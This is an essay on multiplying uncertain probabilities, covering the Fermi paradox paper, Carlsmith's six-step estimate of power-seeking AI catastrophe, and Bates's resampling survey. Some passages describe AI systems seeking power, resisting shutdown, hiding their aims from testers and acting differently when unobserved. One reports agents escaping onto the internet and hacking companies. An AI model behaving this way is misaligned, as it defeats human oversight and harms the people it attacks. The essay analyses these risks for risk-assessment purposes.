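# "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" and the multiplication of estimates of AI catastrophe

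## The 2018 paper: why single estimates made an empty galaxy look impossible

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars shows no sign of any civilization except humanity. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) traced the puzzle to the way astronomers multiplied single best guesses for several very uncertain quantities, which made an empty galaxy look almost impossible. When the calculation includes the uncertainty in each quantity, an empty galaxy is no longer surprising. Other writers have since applied this lesson to the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because estimates of that risk, above all Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, also multiply uncertain numbers. Alex Bates has tried the 2018 method on the AI case. Whether the lesson holds for AI depends on what went wrong in the galaxy calculation.

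The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where the aliens were. If each star has even a modest chance of hosting intelligent life, a galaxy with so many stars should contain many civilizations, and some of them should have had time to spread or send signals. People have suggested that aliens hide, or that they destroy themselves before they can travel. These explanations have to hold for almost every civilization, because if 99% destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still spread across the galaxy.

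The usual tool for estimating how many there should be is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake formulated in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. R is the number of stars that form there each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, f_i is the fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the average number of years a civilization stays detectable.

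Most users of the equation enter a point estimate, a single number, for each factor. The alternative is a probability distribution, which spreads belief over all the values the factor might have. A distribution has a mean, the average of the possible values weighted by their probability, and a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. For a product of very uncertain factors, the mean and median can differ by many powers of ten.

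### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

Sandberg and colleagues introduce the problem with a toy example. Suppose the probability that a civilization arises around a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and learning one factor would give no information about the others. The galaxy has 100 billion stars.

Point estimates set each factor to 0.1, the middle of its interval. The product is one in a billion per star, so the galaxy should have 100 inhabited stars. The probability that no star is inhabited is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of 100 billion, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who believed that figure would find an empty sky paradoxical.

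To use distributions instead of single estimates, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each of the nine factors from its interval, multiplies the values, and calculates the chance of an empty galaxy for that product. Averaged over many repetitions, that chance is 21.45%.

The mean number of inhabited stars is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, which is still one in a billion per star. But the median is only about 9, and in roughly a quarter of the draws the expected number is below one. The mean is much higher than the median because in a minority of draws most of the factors come out high, giving up to 51,200 inhabited stars.

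The chance of an empty galaxy does change, because it is a curved function of the per-star probability p. It is 1 when p is zero, falls steeply as p rises, and then levels off just above zero. Doubling p from one in a billion to two in a billion lowers the chance from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to about 10⁻⁸⁷, both effectively zero. Cutting p to one in 100 billion raises it to 37%. Low values of p therefore raise the average chance of an empty galaxy far more than high values can lower it, and a calculation that uses only the mean of p leaves out this effect.

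The two methods agree for a single star. The chance that it has a civilization is p, so using the single estimate of p and averaging over its possible values both give one in a billion. Their answers for an empty galaxy, 10⁻⁴⁴ and 21%, differ only because the galaxy has 100 billion stars that all have the same unknown p.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *SSC Journal Club*, illustrated the point by imagining God flipping a coin to decide whether to make 10 billion alien civilizations (heads) or none (tails). The average is five billion, but someone who sees no aliens has no paradox to explain, because the coin evidently landed tails.

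### Two models of the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues based their first estimate with real inputs on the literature. Published values of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100, high enough to produce a paradox if taken at face value. They broke these estimates into their factors, drew one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the draws, and repeated this many times. This resampling gave a mean of 53 million civilizations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. (N is an expected number, so the exact chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e⁻ᴺ, which differs here by about one percentage point.) The chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough to leave humanity alone in the observable universe, was 10%.

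The published estimates are guesses, so it is fair to question what they can establish. Sandberg answers in a FAQ, also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), that they are probably too narrow and too optimistic, since sceptics about aliens publish less on the subject, and that even so they yield a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. This answer works for the 30% figure. It gives less support to the 10% figure, because only five published values of f_l lie between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁵, with all the rest between 0.001 and 1, and the confidence interval around the 10% runs from 0.2% to 20%.

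The authors based their second model on their own view of the science. They gave six factors log-uniform distributions, in which every power of ten within a range is equally likely. The ranges were 1 to 100 new stars a year, 0.1 to 1 for both f_p and n_e, 0.001 to 1 for f_i, 0.01 to 1 for f_c, and 100 years to 10 billion years for L.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" handles f_l differently, treating the origin of life as a chemical accident that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable material, over a time t. The fraction of planets with life is then f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt). The available time is uncertain by about three powers of ten, and the volume by twenty or more, since the setting might be a whole ocean or a thin film near a source of heat. The rate is far more uncertain. If life had to wait for a long molecule to come together by chance, the waiting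 time grows exponentially with the length of the molecule, so a modest uncertainty about the length produces an enormous uncertainty about the rate. The paper puts a bell curve on the logarithm of λVt, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The curve is centred on one origin of life per planet, a generous choice that works against the paper's conclusion.

This model gives a mean of 27 million civilizations and a median of 0.32. The chance that N is below 1 is 52%, and the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is 38%.

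The 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends entirely on f_l, the factor for the origin of life. If f_l is 1 and the other six factors take the lowest values the model allows, N is still 10⁻⁵, a hundred thousand times too high for us to be alone there. Sandberg and colleagues also set the other six factors to the most optimistic published values, left only f_l uncertain, and still got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 32% in the observable universe. The spread in λVt is so wide that it is nearly always either huge or minute, which puts f_l close to 1 or close to 0. Alexander's coin is a fair picture of this distribution, which Lumina, a software company that rebuilt the model, describes as almost collapsing into two points.

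Lumina's rebuild gave 48% for the galaxy instead of 52%. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48%, and 26% instead of 38% for the observable universe. The likely cause is a confusion of units. The middle half of Lumina's distribution for λVt runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, which fits a standard deviation of 50 natural-logarithm units, or about 22 powers of ten, but the 2018 paper specifies 50 powers of ten. If so, the mismatch usefully shows how much the results depend on the spread. Cutting it by more than half lowers the figure for the galaxy by only four points and the figure for the observable universe by twelve.

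All of these are credences, or degrees of belief, before accounting for the absence of visible aliens. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then uses Bayes' rule to include that evidence. How far the 52% rises depends on what one thinks astronomers have ruled out. A search of 1,000 stars that found nothing raises it only to 53%, and the absence of any civilization within 18 parsecs (about 59 light-years) raises it to 57%. A survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no galaxy-wide engineering raises it to 66%. If civilizations tend to spread from star to star, the fact that none has settled this part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%. The corresponding range for the observable universe is 39% to 85%.

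The update mostly changes the factor with the widest distribution. It lowers the median of f_l by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median of L by a factor of 2 at most. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence that technological civilizations are short-lived. Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever very unlikely step keeps lifeless matter from turning into a civilization that spans a galaxy. On these numbers, that step is probably in humanity's past. This conclusion would fail if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

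### Correlated factors

Both models treat the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already shown that changing this assumption can reverse a conclusion. They divided the development of a visible supercivilization into three steps, each with its own probability: a planet develops simple life, that life leads to a civilization like humanity's, and that civilization becomes visible across the universe. Discovering alien microbes would be bad news if the three probabilities are independent, because it would make the first step look easy and the later ones harder. It would be good news if the probabilities always have the same value, since the later steps would then look easy too, though Verendel and Häggström thought this second assumption too extreme to adopt.

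Sandberg and colleagues answer in a footnote. They consider panspermia, the spread of life from one planet to another, and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions at once, and find that both have a modest effect. In a separate essay, *The Drake equation and correlations*, Sandberg adds waves of colonization and again finds no natural process that would make the factors strongly correlated. But these are correlations between neighbouring places or times. Verendel and Häggström meant a correlation in our beliefs about the factors, which arises because nobody knows whether the universe is generally friendly or generally hostile to complexity.

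In the extreme case of the toy example, all nine factors are the same unknown number between 0 and 0.2. The mean of the product then no longer equals the product of the means, and the expected number of inhabited stars rises from 100 to 5,120. The chance of an empty galaxy also rises, to about 28%. This kind of correlation can therefore make an estimate of the mean badly wrong without bringing the paradox back.

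### The choice of factors and distributions

The inputs are a weaker point. Four of the seven factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so greater uncertainty about them stretches the distribution downwards. Thinking of a new way for life to begin could widen the range for f_l and so lower the estimate, even though an extra route to life should raise it. The estimate also depends on what is counted, since including habitable moons would increase n_e. Only f_l gets a special model. If it had a log-uniform distribution like the other factors, with a range from 0.01 to 1, the smallest possible N would be 10⁻⁷. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe would then be exactly zero, and the probability that N is below 1 in the galaxy would fall from 52% to about 20%.

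The complaint about fractions has a good answer, which is that the lopsidedness belongs to the problem itself. A paradox arises only if someone can show that none of the factors is tiny, and nobody can show that for f_l. The best evidence that f_l isn't tiny is that life on Earth began early, within a few hundred million years of the planet's formation. But if intelligence usually takes billions more years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early, so Earth's early start is much weaker evidence than it looks.

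The complaint about the special model is largely right. Fifty powers of ten is a judgement call, and Lumina considers the resulting range implausibly large. But the result for the galaxy still holds. The chance that N is below 1 was 17% when Lumina fixed f_l at 16%, and 23% with a mild distribution that averages about 9%, so an empty galaxy would need little explanation.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, reach a similar result without the enormous range for the origin of life. In their model, planets move at random between four stages, from lifeless to "Space Age", and the average wait for life varies over only four powers of ten. They estimate the probability that a signal from within 500 light-years has reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that anyone could have received it. Across 100,000 random settings, the median probability is below 0.42, even if 60% of stars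 have a habitable planet, and below 0.06 if evolution elsewhere takes about as long as it did on Earth. These probabilities are low partly because a galaxy could hold many civilizations and still send Earth nothing in 65 years. Using the median also makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Someone unsure of the settings should use the mean, which can differ considerably from the median because the probabilities cluster at both ends of the scale.

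*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea that intelligence had to pass several very improbable steps, an idea on which the Great Filter depends. Enough evidence of that kind, extended to the origin of life, would rule out very low values for the biological factors and make an empty galaxy puzzling again.

Baak and Snoek impose a different kind of lower limit. They argue that the Drake equation counts all civilizations, including humanity, so any parameter values that make even one civilization wildly improbable conflict with the fact that we exist. If n is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, and n must exceed 0.051 for that chance to reach 5%. Discarding values of n below this limit cuts the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to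 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%.

Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is contested. Verendel and Häggström, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, leave humanity's existence out of the evidence, because any observers will find that they have evolved, however unlikely that was. But the dispute matters mainly for the larger claim, about the observable universe. Fermi's question was about the galaxy, where there is still a one-in-three chance of finding nobody even if Baak and Snoek are right.

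## Carlsmith's 2021 report: six steps to an AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the nearest thing to a Drake equation for AI risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

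Carlsmith considered one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective has a reason to gain power and to resist being switched off. Such a system would be harder to contain than a nuclear leak because it would act against attempts to contain it.

He called these systems APS systems, after three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is accurate enough for the system to predict the effects of, for example, gaining more computing power or people trying to turn it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat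 the best human Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

### The six steps

| Step | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
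| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each figure is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The 40% for disempowerment is therefore its probability if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the figures in order gives cumulative probabilities of 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%.

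For timelines, Carlsmith relied on his own forecast, informed by several investigations at Open Philanthropy. One of them, a model by Ajeya Cotra, put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. He thought anything below 10% would be "weirdly confident". He gave the incentives step 80% because many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. Most of the other 20% was for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized programs do those tasks instead.

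The difficulty of alignment was harder to judge. Developers select AI systems by how they behave in training, which gives little direct control over their objectives. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it will meet, and developers can limit both those situations and its abilities. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected testing to expose many dangerous systems unless they hid their aims, which he considered a fairly specific behaviour.

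If tempting but dangerous systems do exist, Carlsmith expected the less careful developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. But smaller accidents would probably come first as warnings, and everyone has good reason to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He therefore gave high-impact failures a probability of 65%. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is far less than the disempowerment of humanity, though a society that had let AI cause that much damage might not regain control. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought much about the 95% he gave the last step, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He took this concept, which means a catastrophe that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, from Toby Ord, a co-author of the 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox.

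### What kind of number the 5% is

Carlsmith multiplies his numbers as Drake did, but they are a different kind of number. In Drake's equation, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins has a true but unknown value, which a large enough survey would reveal.

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is a credence that he could use as betting odds. It is not an estimate of an unknown frequency, because history will happen only once. The 40% already includes his doubts. If he thought that another year of study was equally likely to move him to 20% or to 60%, his credence today would still be 40%.

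The range around Carlsmith's estimate shows how easily it might move. His total was about 1% with low values for every step and about 40% with high values. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He wanted readers to hold the figures "very lightly", and gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" is too vague to argue with. He also restated the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he did not think this was much of a check because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not pass through every step.

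### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, and a published table sets them beside Carlsmith's. All figures here are percentages.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
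| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
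| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares used his own breakdown, so most of his row is blank. His overall estimate is nearly four million times the philosopher David Thorstad's.

Most of that gap comes from two steps. Thorstad put alignment difficulty at 0.1% because he wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and disempowerment at 0.5% because he doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both steps, his total would be about 0.7%. The second anonymous reviewer also gave disempowerment a very low probability, and may have misread the catastrophe step.

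Among the other reviewers who used the six steps, the highest estimate for each of these two steps is only about five times the lowest. Estimates for timelines and high-impact failures vary more, by a factor of nine or ten, but in each case one person accounts for much of the spread. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070 and then thought high-impact failures almost certain. The first anonymous reviewer gave nearly the reverse, with 90% for timelines and 10% for high-impact failures. Both ended at 2%, so reviewers can agree on the total while disagreeing widely about the steps used to calculate it.

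### The estimate in 2026

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that raised his total from 5% to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate steps. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. This may not be a further increase, since "more than 10%" was already in double digits and the newer statement has no 2070 deadline. But he also wrote that he had become more pessimistic after spending much of the year working out the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligent AI safe. The plan depended on luck, or on getting help from AI systems whose work people would struggle to check.

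Meanwhile, events have largely settled the first two steps. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in an update to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state, and hacking is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list. They also describe AI agents at OpenAI that got out onto the internet, coordinated to acquire resources, and in July hacked other companies. This takes planning and at least some understanding of how resources and access are useful. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher warns that models have become so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to learn how the models behave when they think nobody is watching.

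These writers are all alarmed about AI. The definition also leaves some room for argument, because Carlsmith required an APS system to automate its tasks almost fully. But he deliberately made the definition broad enough to include systems too weak to threaten humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That finding is relevant to the disempowerment step but doesn't affect the timelines step. On a plain reading of the definition, APS systems now exist, more than forty years before the deadline.

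Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that planning and strategic awareness would be useful enough to create strong incentives to build such AI. That now looks too low, since companies already compete to sell agents that automate hours of a programmer's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, ridiculed Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, but Carlsmith's claim was narrower.

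If we assume both steps are met, the estimate becomes 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 10%. This holds only if the four remaining numbers were properly conditional, that is, if Carlsmith really imagined a world with APS systems and strong incentives to build them, and judged the later steps from there. He warned that this is hard to do.

Even if he succeeded, his numbers were conditional on APS systems arriving at any time before 2070, and he was optimistic about alignment partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress. An early arrival takes most of that time away. The events of 2026 also bear on the later steps. Agents have broken into other companies, which suggests that developers will run systems they cannot control, but such incidents are also the kind of warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead to correction. So 10% follows from his 2021 figures, but a fresh estimate would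 require reconsidering all four.

The same update raises Wallace's total from 2% to 21%, because most of his optimism was about timelines. It raises the first anonymous reviewer's total only to 5%, and Thorstad's is still about 0.00015%.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using any estimate of this kind. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a trustworthy theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, since they can count small impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction by AI has no close precedent, and nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

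That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is making "a wild guess", Axios reports.

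Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records do not solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and because overestimating rare events hardly worsens a forecaster's score under common scoring rules. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. Reliably telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It is a weaker reason to doubt that anyone can distinguish Carlsmith's 5% from Kokotajlo's 65%, since a forecaster who regularly said 65% when 5% was right would soon have a noticeably worse record.

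Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The best reply is that a probability nobody can estimate reliably could be high as well as low. A reader who made this point in a comment under the essay asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would make things worse when forecasts are so unreliable. Waiting for a better estimate is a bet that the risk is small. As Carlsmith noted, people's actions express bets about the future whether or not they write down a number.

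Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This principle about government doesn't show that the risk is low, and someone who thinks the harm could be irreversible may reasonably put the burden on the developers instead. Their objection is strongest against using a figure like 5% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives another defence of forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones, and Carlsmith's breakdown turns part of the question into milestones. Events so far fit Kokotajlo's 77% for timelines better than Wallace's 10%. But a good forecast of when APS systems would arrive is weak evidence of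 good judgement about whether people can keep control of them.

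## Bates's essay: the Fermi method applied to AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied the 2018 paper's resampling method to Carlsmith's steps. He surveyed 42 people. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, while resampling the answers gave about 1.6%. The difference comes almost entirely from averaging the numbers in two different ways. Bates also argued that the spread of possible risks matters for what people should do, a claim that is harder to dismiss.

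Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or lose most of its potential. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap substitutes for all human workers would. He offered $1.5 million for an analysis that moved this estimate below 3% or above 75%. He defined his probabilities as the odds at which he would be equally willing to take either side of a bet.

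FTX's bankruptcy ended the contest, and Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller one. Bates was one of six winners from 135 submissions and received a third prize of $25,000 (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### The survey and the 5,000 runs

Bates searched two online forums for models that split AI catastrophe into steps and gave each step a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews of it. He dropped the timelines step because the contest assumed AGI would arrive. He also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe. His 42 respondents came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers tend to take AI risk seriously. Fourteen described themselves as at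 least marginally expert.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
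| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

These figures come from the PDF of the essay, which calls them simply averages. In the EA Forum version, posted under the name Froolow, Bates explained that they are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. It gives a lot of weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50% and 0.1%, it is about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is about 25%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% would determine the result regardless of the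 others, so Bates changed such answers to 1% and 99%.

He then built 5,000 artificial estimates, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and their arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

Bates explains the many low results by the way probabilities multiply, since one low draw can lower the product much more than one high draw can raise it. If all six steps have a probability of 60%, the product is 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%. Raising another step to 100%, the maximum, brings the product back only to 1.3%.

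This explains well why a typical run comes out low, but the average is no lower. Suppose one of the six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, which still averages 60%, and the other five stay at 60%. The product is then either 1.6% or 7.8%, which average 4.7%, the same as before.

### Where the fall to 1.6% comes from

The 18.7% comes from multiplying six averages together, whereas the 1.6% is an average of 5,000 products. A fair comparison uses the same kind of average for both, as Bates and his readers did in the comments on the forum version.

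| Calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers at each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then average the 5,000 products | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average the products | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With arithmetic means, resampling doesn't change the result, apart from a little random variation, because the draws are independent and so the mean of the products equals the product of the means. With the geometric mean of odds, it matters a great deal whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication. At a step like incentives, where most answers are close to 100%, the most confident answers raise the average. Most of the products are small, so the smallest values lower their average. Bates acknowledged that he had switched methods partway through. He explained that other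 people calculate the risk by multiplying single estimates, and he wanted to show how much the result changes.

An AI catastrophe is a single event, so it resembles a single star in the toy galaxy. Point estimates and distributions also gave the same result for a single star.

Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were also much higher, on average, than the products of their own six answers, and resampling did not cause this discrepancy. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% for the direct estimates and 2.3% for the products, so at least some respondents must have given six answers that implied a much lower risk than the one they stated. Bates thought they were fairly consistent because he compared the 23.2% with 18.7%, which was not calculated the same way. He also noted that almost all of them put the overall risk above 1.6%, his estimate of the community's best guess.

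### Which average to bet on

Bates called the mean misleading. He quoted Alexander's example of the coin flip that decides how many alien civilizations exist, and added his own example of a shop that orders trousers for the average customer, who has slightly fewer than two legs. Both examples are about quantities, where the average may be a value that never occurs. One commenter replied that probabilities behave differently. If God flips a coin to decide whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% risk of extinction, the risk is 18%, and anyone betting on extinction should use that figure.

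The same reasoning gives a minimum for the whole survey. In 7.6% of the runs the risk was above 35%, so those runs alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. About 5% of the runs were at 50% or higher, which raises the minimum to about 3.4%, above the threshold for the largest prize.

Another commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation but wrote in a personal capacity, tested the geometric mean with a bet on two coins. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and the bettor wins only if both coins land heads. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, someone using 25% would accept it and make $5 on average, while someone using 9% would expect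 to lose about $11 and turn it down.

There are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when the numbers come from different forecasters. The arithmetic mean barely changes if a forecaster says 99.99% instead of 99%, even though the higher figure leaves only a hundredth as much chance of being wrong. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher whom another commenter quoted, knew of two large tests on real forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median in both. But he recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive.

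Bates blurs this distinction by treating the 5,000 runs both as forecasts and as worlds that humanity might live in. If they are possible worlds, the correct average is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%. If they are forecasts, the geometric mean is defensible, but there seems little reason to pool 5,000 artificial forecasts when 42 real ones are available. Bates also could no longer conclude that humanity probably lives in a world where the risk is below 3%, because the runs would describe opinions instead of worlds.

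Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and he agreed that the choice of mean decided whether his essay should change the Future Fund's betting odds. He thought the debate about averages mattered less than the spread. But the contest asked for betting odds, and the arithmetic mean is the right average for those.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few answers. When a commenter suggested removing outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. After trimming, only the answers about disempowerment still varied by a factor of ten or more. Bates replied that real uncertainty could well be that wide, since even a clinical trial of a cancer drug often leaves a wide range of possible effects. Bates's point is a fair reason not to trust the trimmed figure too much, but the fourfold change also casts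 doubt on the original.

### What independent resampling loses

Even the arithmetic mean of 9.65% is probably too low as a summary of what the respondents thought. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers and averaged the results, he got 17.3%, slightly above Beckstead's 15%. The 9.65% figure is nearly half that because it draws each step from a different person.

To take an extreme example, suppose one forecaster gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If resampling draws each step independently from the two forecasters, most runs mix high and low answers in combinations that neither forecaster would accept, and the average falls to 2.6%.

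Carlsmith and nine of his reviewers gave figures for all six steps, and their answers show the same effect. The average of their ten products is 10.6%, but multiplying the average answer at each step gives only 5.6%, which is also the mean that independent resampling would produce. Kokotajlo and Lifland were above the group average at every step, and their two products make up about 70% of the total. Resampling breaks up their consistent pessimism by combining it with other people's lower answers. (Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, although he gave his overall estimate as 65%.)

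Among the same ten people, one optimist moves the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Leaving out Thorstad, whose total was about one in five million, raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.5% to just over 5%, but the arithmetic mean only from 10.6% to 11.8%.

Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" to correlated steps, but he found only modest correlations between the answers in his own survey, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment. He did not think they were large enough to matter. He also argued that an error of about 50% is tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten.

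His own count of the low answers suggests more clustering than that. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and together they gave 19 such answers. If those 19 had been scattered at random, about 16 people would have given at least one, and even one person giving three or more would be surprising. Three people gave that many. Shuffling the answers spreads the low ones across more estimates, so more than a third of the artificial estimates contain an answer below 10%, although only about a quarter of the respondents gave one.

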